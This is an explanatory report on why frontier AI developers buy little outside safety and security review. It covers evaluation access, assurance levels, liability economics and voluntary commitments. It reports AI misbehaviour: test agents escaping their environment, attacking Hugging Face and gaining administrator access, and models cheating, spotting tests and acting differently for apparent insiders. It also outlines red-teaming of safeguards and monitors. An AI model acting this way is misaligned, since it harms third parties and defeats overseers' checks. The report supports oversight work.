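# Why AI developers make little use of outside safety and security experts, and what would change that

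## What outside safety and security review consists of

Outside review is any assessment of an AI developer's models, security or practices by people who do not work for that developer. It matters most for frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which train AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The abilities that make these models useful can also help a criminal break into a network or a poorly trained group work towards a biological weapon. Most of the evidence on how well a developer controls these dangers is confidential, sometimes for good reason, so users, insurers and governments cannot check it themselves. Other industries have dealt with this problem by having independent experts read the confidential material and publish a conclusion, as financial auditors do with company accounts. In AI, the developer mostly decides whether to admit such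 experts, which ones to admit, and what they may publish.

Outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise than internal review, according to *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), a survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American advocacy group. There is some evidence that it works. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that before the release of several models, British and American government testers found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The paper has more than forty authors and is the fullest account of the field. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, advocates the kind of audits it describes. He founded AVERI, an institute whose stated aim is to "envision, enable, and incentivize" them (Brundage, *The Launch of AVERI*).

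### The kinds of work

What a reviewer can find out depends on their access. With black-box access, a reviewer sends inputs to a system and reads the outputs, as a customer does. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the system's workings, such as the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers. White-box access includes the model's weights, the numbers set in training that make up the model. Reviewers may also need material outside the model, such as training data, source code, logs, and internal documents.

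An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do or tends to do. The evaluator sets tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program and writing code to exploit it, and scores the results. Black-box access is enough for a basic test. But a model may refuse a dangerous request that it is able to fulfil, so evaluators also ask for a "helpful-only" version with minimal safeguards, to learn what an attacker could get from the model if its safeguards failed. Success at a task proves that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, because a more skilled evaluator, or the same one with more time, might have got the model to succeed.

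Test results may also differ somewhat from what ordinary users see, because a model's answers can depend on who appears to be asking. In *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, kept the tasks constant and varied the user's apparent identity. The effects were small on average, but the models answered more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company.

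Red-teaming is a deliberate search for ways to make a system fail or cause harm. Red-teamers usually target a model with its safeguards on and look for wording or tricks that get past them. They need access to the product as customers receive it, and preferably the ability to switch off individual filters to see which ones block an attack. One successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a search can come up empty either because the system is secure or because the red-teamer lacks skill. Red-teamers can also target companies' internal safeguards. In October 2026, the nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) reported on a three-week attack on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves). The two testers, one from METR and one from Redwood Research, found several new vulnerabilities.

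Penetration testing applies the same hostile approach to the company's computers. With the company's permission, testers try to break in as an intruder would, combining small weaknesses to reach something valuable, such as the stored weights. They need an agreed list of targets more than access to the model. They can conclude whether a particular team got in, and how.

A security audit is a systematic, evidence-based check of whether a company's claims are true or whether it meets a stated standard. The standard is often SOC 2, a set of criteria from the American accounting profession, or ISO 27001, an international standard for managing information security. The auditor reads policies, samples records and interviews staff, and can conclude that the required controls exist and that people follow them. Some leading developers already buy this work. Brundage and colleagues point out that assessment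 of dangers specific to AI, such as theft of model weights, is far less developed. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a valid certificate about how hard a model would be to steal.

Several developers also have a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company measures and what it does when a threshold is reached. Some also publish a risk report, a written argument that the danger from their current models is low. An outside reviewer examines the argument and the evidence behind it. For its October 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage by AI models, METR received the unredacted text, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, written answers to questions and interviews with key employees. A reviewer with this material can say whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the redactions hide anything important, but will find it much harder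 to discover a relevant fact that the company never mentioned. A review can still lead the company to change its report. METR (2026) published two versions of its review of a later Anthropic risk report, the second to cover changes that it expected Anthropic to make.

The most ambitious kind of review is an audit of the whole organization, covering all of a developer's models and security systems, its computing hardware, and how it makes safety decisions. Auditors need records of who approved a release and why, accounts of how the company used its computing power (which may reveal an unannounced training run), and conversations with staff. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, told Krywko that access to people comes first, because a million documents are no more use to an auditor than none. Such an audit could establish whether a company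 does what it publicly claims to do. Nobody had carried out a full audit, as Brundage and colleagues define it, when they wrote in January 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* did part of this, with a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally.

### Who does the work

Nonprofit evaluators do much of the best-known work. One of them, METR, tests models before release, red-teams internal safeguards and reviews risk reports. It announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Commercial testing firms sell similar services, often in one field. Irregular, for example, evaluated the cyberattack abilities of OpenAI's GPT-5. Large consultancies began doing this work more recently. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, is working with Anthropic as an evaluator, according to Reuters'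 *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

Governments run their own institutes. The largest, Britain's AI Security Institute, has over 100 technical staff and £66 million a year. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, has far less.

Researchers, many of them at universities, also test publicly available products without being paid or invited by a developer. Academics showed, for instance, that a user can split a harmful project into harmless-looking requests and spread them over several accounts, and investigators later found this method in real misuse. Some of this research breaks a product's terms of use, so the researchers want a safe harbor, a promise or law that protects them from legal action if they meet stated conditions.

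The whole specialized workforce is small. Brundage and colleagues put it at a few hundred full-time people, not counting conventional security auditors.

### Why a sound test of one model can mislead

An evaluator could test a developer's main product thoroughly, correctly find it well controlled, and still give a false picture of the company. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating one part as if it stood for the whole, and they describe four ways it happens.

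The developer may run riskier models than the one tested. Frontier companies keep many versions at once, including research models, special versions for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public product. The tested product may also change after the test. Even with the same weights, a new tool or a looser filter can change what users can do with it.

A system can also be unsafe even when each of its parts is safe. A model that refuses a harmful request in a chat window may carry out the same project in pieces when it works as an agent, with access to other software and many steps to take. Finally, a company may protect its public service well but its stored weights badly. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without any of the safeguards that the evaluator tested. At least two frontier developers have already had AI research secrets stolen.

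### The four AI Assurance Levels

Because audits differ so much in depth, Brundage and colleagues propose a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The levels grade how much confidence a reader can place in an audit's conclusion, favorable or not. After a deep audit, for example, an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What may still escape the auditor | Readiness, as judged in January 2026 |
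|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, its chain of thought, some internal information | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Gray-box access, samples of test logs, safety documents, decision records, interviews across departments | Problems in areas not sampled; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, given investment |
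| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, and authority to examine any system or decision | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; tampering in the hardware supply chain | Not yet feasible; possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the infrastructure, short-notice inspections, several independent audit teams | Wholly new methods of evasion | Not yet feasible; possibly late 2027 |

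AAL-2 differs from AAL-1 mainly in that the auditor checks the company's statements instead of largely taking them at face value. The auditor repeats a sample of the company's own tests and confirms that the model under examination is the one customers use. Neither level is likely to expose a company that sets out to deceive. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are meant to do that, but Brundage and colleagues judged them not yet technically or organizationally feasible. Their projected dates for both depend on heavy investment starting soon.

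They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They estimate that an AAL-1 engagement would cost $300,000–$600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the two highest levels several million dollars a year, but they call these estimates very uncertain. The scale is a proposal and has no official standing. Krywko wrote in September 2026 that the field still had no agreed standard for a rigorous audit.

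### Practice as of December 2025

Brundage and colleagues also surveyed what outside reviewers did at the end of 2025. They used published sources where these existed and otherwise drew on their own experience. Several of them work for evaluators, so their use of that experience is both a strength and a weakness of the survey.

Most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. A few could test models before release, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead, and sometimes only days. Even in the pilots with the deepest access that the authors knew of, at Anthropic and OpenAI, evaluators tested through the ordinary programming interface and had limited internal documents, some chain of thought, model versions with fewer safeguards and a single staff interview. Developers also limited how many requests an evaluator could send, or updated the model halfway through a test, which invalidated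 the earlier results. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) likewise found that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time, though two of that paper's five authors also signed the larger paper.

Developers published little about outside tests. They mostly described them in system cards, the documents they publish about a new model's properties and risks, and often left out the methods. Google DeepMind regularly mentioned outside testers without naming them. The contracts that set what an evaluator could examine and publish were almost always confidential.

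Outside reviewers mostly examined models, especially whether they could help with biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber attacks or tended to deceive. Reviewers seldom looked at how a company made its safety decisions, and there was no known explicit outside assessment of any frontier developer's safety culture.

Evaluators' independence was weak because developers took part voluntarily. An evaluator who wanted to see the next model had to stay on good terms with the company that owned it, and some evaluators also took its money. The authors describe an implicit pressure to avoid damaging findings but document no case of an evaluator giving way to it. Participation was also uneven. OpenAI and Anthropic had lasting relationships with outside evaluators, while Meta, Mistral and xAI were less consistent. The authors knew of no outside testing of Chinese systems before release.

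Everything above describes outside review before it changed in autumn 2026. That autumn, Anthropic gave METR employee-level access, according to Reuters. OpenAI also admitted assessors from four organizations, but some researchers found the terms much narrower than promised, according to WXPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### What the law requires

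Few jurisdictions require outside review. Illinois requires audits, but the United States has no federal requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), whose full title includes "Independent Evaluation", is a bill from July 2026, not a law. In the European Union, developers that sign the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice accept independent external evaluation if they can find qualified evaluators, and must give those evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues note that the code does not define "appropriate".

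## Why a developer left to itself buys little outside review

Where the law does not require outside review, a developer decides whether to buy it as it would any other purchase. It pays a fee, releases its product later, shows confidential material to outsiders and may receive a report it would rather keep private. The review lowers the risk of an accident, but most of the harm would fall on other people.

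### One release decision in numbers

Suppose a developer has finished its own tests of a new model and is considering an outside review before release. In purely financial terms, it gains from the review if:

s·q·p·L + B > F + D + K

| Term | Meaning | Invented figure |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the model causes a serious harm, after the developer's own testing | 1% |
| L | Total cost of that harm to everyone | $10 billion |
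| q | Chance that reviewers find the problem in time to prevent the harm | 30% |
| s | Share of the harm that the developer itself would bear | 10% |
| B | Gain in sales and trust | $0 |
| F | Fee and staff time | $2 million |
| D | Cost of delay | $10 million |
| K | Expected cost of leaks and damaging findings | $0 |

In a hypothetical example, a developer has a 1% chance of causing a $10 billion loss, which is an expected loss of $100 million. An outside review would reduce that by 30%, so it is worth $30 million to society. The review costs $12 million, so the public would want the developer to buy it. But the developer bears only 10% of the harm, so the review would save it $3 million and leave it $9 million worse off.

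Three changes to the figures give different results:

| Case | Value to the developer | Cost | Does review pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | $3 million | $12 million | No |
| s rises to 50% | $15 million | $12 million | Yes |
| s stays at 10%, but rivals face the same delay, so D falls to $2 million | $3 million | $4 million | No |
| As in the row above, and buyers add B = $2 million | $5 million | $4 million | Yes |

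If nothing else changes, s has to exceed 40% before the developer buys a review. The last row combines two measures, neither of which would be enough on its own. With the full delay, an extra $2 million in sales would raise the developer's gain from a review to only $5 million, against a cost of $12 million.

Real developers know neither p nor q. They can also choose how deep a review goes, which changes q, F, D and K together.

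### Other people bear most of the harm

Economists use the term "externality" for a harm that falls on people other than the one who made the decision. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. In November, California sued OpenAI over this and other incidents. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026), the state's Attorney General says computer users should not have to "bear the cost of protecting themselves" from AI companies' unsafe experiments. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

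A lawsuit can raise s by moving some of the cost back to the developer, but how much depends on what the court can order. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each proven violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would come to $400,000, a fifth of the invented fee for one review. The actual sum could be much larger, because a court might count violations differently and the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. But a fixed penalty per violation does not depend on how much harm was done.

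Even a court that charged a developer for all the harm it caused could not collect more than the developer owns. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out what this does to a firm's decisions. A firm spends an amount x on care, and the probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises. Society wants the x that minimizes

x + p(x)·L

If the firm's assets, y, are smaller than L, then y is the most it can lose. A firm that must pay for any accident it causes, and that weighs risks by their average cost, will therefore minimize

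x + p(x)·y

A company that could cause more harm than its assets can cover takes too little care, because it treats the loss as if it were only as large as those assets. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars in losses.

This means s cannot exceed y/L in the release decision. A developer with $1 billion in assets that causes $10 billion of harm has an s of at most 10%, even if a court holds it responsible for every dollar. A company the size of Google could pay $10 billion, so its assets would limit s only for much larger harms. Its s may still be low for other reasons, for example if victims cannot trace the harm to its model or each lost too little to sue.

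According to Shavell (2005), people who could not pay for the harm they might cause engage in risky activities too often and take too little care when they do. A developer in that position might release a model it should have held back and also skimp on outside review.

The liability rule also matters. Under a negligence rule, a firm that took proper care owes nothing, so it gains more from taking care. If courts treated outside review as part of proper care, the developer in the example could avoid its whole expected liability of $10 million by buying a review, instead of saving only $3 million. The $10 million saving would still be less than the review's $12 million cost.

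Shavell assumed that care takes effort, but firms mostly pay for it in money. *Excessive spending by firms to avoid accidents* (Van 't Veld and Hutchinson, 2009) notes that several authors who changed this assumption found that some firms unable to pay for an accident take too much care, because money already spent on care can't be lost to victims. With an accident probability of 1%, though, the effect is small. The firm would have lost the $12 million anyway in one case out of a hundred, so the review effectively costs it $11.88 million.

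### Buyers cannot tell careful developers from careless ones

Customers might pay extra for a safer model if they could recognize one. They mostly rely on the developers' own statements, and a careless developer can make the same statements as a careful one. The economist George Akerlof described the consequences in 1970, using the used-car market as an example. Buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer what an average car is worth. Owners of good cars find that too low and withdraw, which lowers the average quality, and then buyers offer even less.

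Suppose, again with invented figures, that customers would pay a developer $6 million more if they knew it was careful, that being careful costs $4 million, and that half of all developers are careful. If customers can't tell which developers are careful, they will pay each one only $3 million more. A careful developer then loses $1 million on its precautions, while a careless one keeps the full $3 million. This gives careful developers a reason to cut back on precautions, and as they do, the extra payment shrinks toward zero.

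Brundage and colleagues expect this kind of adverse selection in AI because responsible developers spend more on safety than less cautious ones, which can make similar claims. This is an argument, and they do not measure the effect. They propose an audit that buyers trust, so that buyers can reward the developers that pass. That reward is the B in the example.

The gain in sales will be small or absent for some developers. Brundage and colleagues point out that a few, such as Safe Superintelligence Inc., do not make selling to outside customers a priority. Buyers may also be unable to tell a thorough review from a shallow one. For example, a shallow review that costs $1.5 million in all and has a q of only 3% would save the developer $300,000 in expected harm. If it also brought in the same $2 million in sales as a thorough review, the developer would make $800,000 on it. The thorough review,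 at $12 million, would still lose the developer $7 million. A developer that chooses and pays its own reviewer can opt for the shallow review.

### Delay costs more when rivals do not wait

In the example, D is the largest cost. Of the $10 million, $8 million might be sales lost to rivals that released first, and $2 million the loss from receiving income later. If every rival had to wait too, only the $2 million loss would remain. All the developers might therefore prefer a rule that makes everyone wait, but each still loses by waiting alone.

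The $8 million is a loss to the developer but not to society, because rivals receive it. Without it, the review costs society about $4 million, so the public has an even stronger interest in the review than the first calculation suggested. Brundage and colleagues similarly argue that if audits are voluntary and only some companies take part, the responsible ones carry the cost while the public remains exposed to risks from the rest.

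Some evidence suggests that competition reduces the time for review. In July 2026, testers said they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Brundage and colleagues describe internal pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or approve a model early to meet its release date. California alleges that OpenAI put growth and fast development ahead of safety, and OpenAI has yet to answer the allegation in court. None of this evidence shows how much a week's delay costs a developer. For a developer with large sales, the cost could be well above the figure in the example.

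### Leaks, and findings that reach a court

Setting K at zero makes the case for review look stronger than it is. The confidential material that a thorough reviewer needs could leak, and some of it falls under privacy law or export controls that limit what foreign nationals may see. A developer may also worry that its methods will reach another developer, because the same few evaluators work for several of them.

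Other industries have ways to reduce this risk. Merging companies, for example, put sensitive documents in an isolated "clean room" where only a small separate team can read them. AI developers can likewise have reviewers work on site or on monitored devices. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a secure on-site environment among the terms for its new outside assessors. Such arrangements lower K but add to F. A more technical solution would let each side run a test without seeing the other's secrets, but when Brundage and colleagues wrote, Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute had tried it only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

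The fear of leaks can also affect what a developer's own staff tell reviewers. OpenAI fired three employees in October 2026 for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. One, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed that account. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who fear for their jobs will be less open with reviewers.

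Damaging findings are the other part of K. A reviewer's report can become written proof that a company knew of a danger, and an opposing lawyer may later ask for it. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the California suit draws partly on OpenAI's own disclosures. The same month, four organizations, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) uses the companies' own investigations against them, citing reports that several were investigating large numbers of incidents.

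Both suits use published accounts, so they are only indirect evidence of what a confidential review would cost a developer. They do help explain why a company's lawyers might advise against creating more documents. The essay *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests that companies may hold back important results because they worry about publicity or regulation. It adds that more ordinary reasons, such as the time it takes to write a paper, probably explain most of what stays private.

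Not looking for problems also carries a legal risk. California alleges that OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped, and it cites the fact that OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face as evidence of poor monitoring. A developer that avoids review leaves less evidence that it knew of problems, but may therefore find it harder to show that it was careful.

### Few evaluators and expensive tests

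A developer that decides to buy a review may have trouble finding one. Only a few hundred people specialize in this work, and a deep review can occupy several of them for months. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a project in which six people from Apollo, an evaluation organization, will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study one subject, whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Thirty projects of that size at once would take 180 people.

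The supply of outside reviewers is hard to expand quickly. Many qualified people own shares in the companies that need reviewing. Brundage and colleagues observe that excluding all of them could leave too few reviewers, while admitting them without safeguards creates conflicts of interest. Evaluators are also much poorer than the companies they examine. An evaluator that fears a lawsuit over an unfavorable report may sensibly turn down the riskiest systems, which most need review.

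Some tests are expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client had asked for a harder version of a popular cybersecurity test, one in which a model must find and exploit serious unpublished flaws. To build it responsibly, his company would have to buy information about such flaws. One flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and the other bidders include the Russian and North Korean governments. A test with twenty flaws would cost $1 million to $2 million before anyone ran it, and a flaw is no longer useful for the test once it becomes public.

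One frontier developer dismissed the problem, telling Canal that its model could search the open internet for new flaws instead. That would be cheaper for the developer, but partly because the owners of the systems it searched would bear the risk.

Evaluators also need computing power, and longer tests require more of it. Axios reports that testers often reach the developer's cap on requests before they can finish a large evaluation. The results are also getting harder to interpret. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that models cheat more than they used to and increasingly recognize when someone is testing them. A model that behaves well only during tests lowers q, however much the developer pays.

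Developers can go without outside review, so a shortage of evaluators doesn't raise prices and attract new suppliers as it would in most markets. An evaluator that hires and trains twenty people has no assurance that anyone will buy their work next year. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that the field needs "a viable business model". Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, many of whom already have the technical skills, to work on audits. They also warn that demand growing faster than the supply of good auditors will encourage corner-cutting.

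### Developers' reasons for declining

A developer's own testers usually know the system better than outsiders do, because they have more access and can follow a model through training instead of first seeing it shortly before release. *In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, acknowledges this deeper access and calls the companies' internal teams "phenomenal", but argues that no single team can cover everything. About a billion people use these systems, in dozens of languages, and the internal testers probably do not include fluent speakers of every one.

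Companies with strong security departments hire penetration testers for a similar reason, since colleagues who work together tend to overlook the same things. A developer also has stronger commercial reasons to look for flaws that spoil its product than for flaws that hurt strangers. Outsiders may therefore add most by looking for flaws that hurt strangers, where s is low and the developer has least reason to pay them.

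Developers are also right that some tests achieve little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it now offers the deeper kind of review it recommends, but the timing of the incident supports the argument. If the review in the example had a q of only 3%, it would be worth $3 million to society but cost $4 million, even excluding sales lost to rivals, so the developer would be right to refuse it.

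But developers are partly responsible for weak reviews. They decide when evaluators can test a model and how much access they get, and a short test of a finished model keeps D and K low for the developer. Chan told Axios that the short testing periods and limited access result from evaluators' dependence on developers' goodwill. If a company gives an evaluator four days and finds the results uninformative, it has learned little about what the same evaluator could do in four months.

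The evidence that outsiders find what insiders miss is stronger than the evidence that internal testing is enough. Government testers found flaws before several releases, and METR and Redwood Research found flaws in OpenAI's monitoring system. In the Hugging Face case, the victim alerted OpenAI to an attack that OpenAI's monitoring had missed. Outside researchers later found more incidents, according to NPR.

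The comparison does not always favor outsiders. NPR notes that OpenAI reportedly admitted to California 80 or more losses of control, more than outside researchers had discovered independently. OpenAI had records that the researchers could not see, so the difference supports giving reviewers more access as much as it supports relying on internal teams. These individual cases show that q is above zero, but nobody can calculate from them how often a review would prevent a serious harm.

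### Why some developers buy review anyway

The terms vary by company and by kind of harm. For some failures s is close to 100%. California alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents broke into the company's own infrastructure and gained administrator-level access to critical systems. OpenAI itself would suffer most of the harm from such a failure, so it has a strong reason to pay for help preventing it. Some outside work is also useful in day-to-day development. Goodfire, one of the four organizations that OpenAI admitted in November 2026, will analyze models during training to help with debugging, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

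A developer may also reduce its legal risk by citing an outside review in a dispute, although the same review gives its opponents material to use against it. When California sued OpenAI, the company's spokesperson pointed out that it had commissioned and published an independent report on the Hugging Face incident, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

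Political pressure increases B. OpenAI said that its new assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, stresses that no one was forcing OpenAI to admit the assessors, whereas ITPro writes that political pressure forced it to. Both descriptions can be right, because OpenAI had no legal duty to admit them but, after a summer of incidents, had a good deal to gain from being seen to do so. OpenAI announced the assessments on the day California sued, although it had said in October that it was already finalizing the contracts.

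Some executives and employees also care about harm to strangers, whether or not a court would make the company pay for it. In the inequality, that concern has the same effect as a higher s. Employees who have this concern can influence a company because they are expensive to replace. CNBC reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development of advanced models after researchers had left the company and voiced concerns about the dangers. He pledged to admit independent evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea. Once one leading developer has made such an offer, its rivals have to explain why they won't do the same.

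These motives are real, but most depend on public attention or on who runs the company. A developer that buys review for these reasons can buy less when attention fades or its leadership changes.

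## The voluntary commitments of 2023 and 2024 and what came of them

Governments first tried to increase outside review by asking companies to promise it. President Biden's administration obtained one set of promises in July 2023, and a summit in Seoul produced another in May 2024. Neither set came with a penalty for breaking it. Such promises don't change the fee, the delay or the developer's share of any harm in the release decision. They affect that decision only through B, the gain in trust. A company that breaks its word may lose some trust, but only if people outside the company can tell.

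### What the companies promised

Seven companies signed the White House commitments in July 2023, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined a year later. Two of the eight promises in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) involve outsiders. The companies agreed to red-team their models, both internally and externally, for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves. They also agreed to encourage outsiders to find and report weaknesses.

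Sixteen companies signed the Seoul commitments at first, including China's Zhipu and France's Mistral. They again promised to encourage outside reports of weaknesses, and they added a promise to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*. The text in ETO AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) also covers outside evaluation, in much softer terms. Both documents left the important choices to the companies:

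| Subject | Qualifying words | What the company could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming, 2023 | "including drawing on independent domain experts" | Which experts, how many, for how long and with what access |
| Models covered, 2023 | "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier" | Whether outsiders tested a model that merely matched its rivals |
| Reports of weaknesses, 2023 | "bounty systems, contests, or prizes" | The size of the reward, which weaknesses counted and whether the finder had legal protection |
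| Outside evaluation, 2024 | "should also consider results from internal and external evaluations as appropriate" | Whether to have an outside evaluation at all |

The July 2023 wording did not require a company to have a new model tested by outsiders if the model was only as good as GPT-4. The White House closed part of this gap in September, when it began comparing each new model with the same company's previous best (Wang, Huang and colleagues, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, 2025). The Seoul wording has a different gap. Companies are supposed to consider the results of outside evaluations, but that sentence does not oblige them to arrange any.

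PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted at the time that the 2023 commitments did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

### Outside evaluation in May 2024

Ten months after the first promises, AI Lab Watch's *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators* counted the outside evaluations for dangerous abilities that developers had allowed before release. METR, then called ARC Evals, had tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2 in the first half of 2023, but seemed to have had no special access since. In the only recent case on public record, Google DeepMind had shared two Gemini models with outside groups, apparently including Britain's government institute. Those testers could not fine-tune the models (train them further) to bring out hidden abilities.

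The best-known outside evaluations came before the White House commitments, and there were fewer after them. But the companies had not necessarily broken their word, because they had promised red-teaming. Google DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta all said they had used external red-teamers, and Microsoft said it was building up its capacity to do so.

AI Lab Watch explains why external red-teaming and evaluations are not interchangeable. In red-teaming, several experts in a subject such as bioengineering generally each spent about ten hours trying to draw dangerous behavior out of a model. In an evaluation, a specialist team ran standardized tests that it had spent roughly 10,000 hours developing. A company could therefore keep its promise with external red-teaming, which was cheaper and quicker.

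Access has widened since then. METR now says it has piloted risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. But when Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice at the end of 2025, most evaluators still had only the same access as any customer.

### What companies could show by the end of 2024

Wang and colleagues made the most systematic check of the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company uses external red-teamers, and asked each question about all 16 signatories. A company earned a point only if its own published documents showed that it had kept the commitment. The researchers stopped collecting evidence on December 31, 2024. Two of them scored all 480 answers separately and agreed on 363, and all four researchers discussed the rest.

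The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%. The six best scores all went to members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association:

| Company | Overall | Red-teaming | Outside reports of weaknesses | Security of model weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Anthropic | 80% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Google | 77% | 67% | 50% | 33% |
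| Microsoft | 73% | 33% | 100% | 67% |
| Amazon | 67% | 33% | 50% | 33% |
| Meta | 67% | 67% | 50% | 0% |
| Average of all 16 | 53% | 35% | 34% | 17% or 23% |

The paper is inconsistent about how Palantir, a data-analysis company, scored on the security of model weights. Its text lists Palantir among the companies with no points, which makes the average 17%, but its table of scores gives Palantir full points, which makes the average 23%.

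Eight of the 16 companies earned the point for using outsiders in red-teaming: Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Scale AI and Stability AI. Only Anthropic and OpenAI showed that their red-teaming covered every danger on the White House list. The average red-teaming score of 35% somewhat understates what frontier developers did, because several signatories, such as Salesforce and Adobe, are mainly in other businesses. The six companies in the table averaged 67% on red-teaming, and the other ten averaged 17%.

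These scores measure what companies published, which may understate or overstate what they did. Most of the promises did not require a company to publish anything, so a zero may mean only that the company disclosed nothing. That is especially likely for the security of model weights, since a detailed description of the defenses could help a thief. Scores can also be too high, because Wang and colleagues accepted the companies' own descriptions and gave credit for helpful steps even when other conduct by the same company pointed the opposite way. OpenAI's 100% for red-teaming is based on its documents, and nobody has checked how good the red-teaming was.

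The scores also don't measure what the promises achieved. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that signed in September 2023. The early signers had slightly longer to publish documents, but Wang and colleagues suspect these companies scored higher because their existing practices were closer to what the White House asked for. If so, the companies mostly promised to do what they were already doing.

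All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Describing a product's abilities helps sell it. The companies were much less consistent about keeping promises to involve outsiders, which cost money and could produce unwelcome findings.

### Weaknesses that outsiders find uninvited

Software companies have long used bug bounties, which are standing offers to pay anyone who finds a security flaw in their products and reports it responsibly. The White House commitments extended the idea to AI systems and to "unsafe behaviors", such as a model helping with an attack when prompted in certain ways. A company could keep this promise by adding its AI systems to an existing program or by creating a new bounty, contest or prize.

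By the end of 2024, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI had earned the points for both. Adobe, Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta had earned one, and the other eight companies had earned neither. Salesforce claimed credit for its bug bounty, but Wang and colleagues did not award the point because the company did not specify that the bounty covered AI systems.

A zero here is stronger evidence of inaction than a zero for the security of model weights, because a company that offers a bounty needs to advertise it to get reports.

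Even a generous bounty may not protect the person who reports a flaw. AI companies' terms of service commonly forbid attempts to get around a model's safeguards. This lets the companies act against criminals, but it also covers good-faith testers, who make the same attempts. The company may suspend a tester's account, which ends the research, and the tester may also fear a lawsuit.

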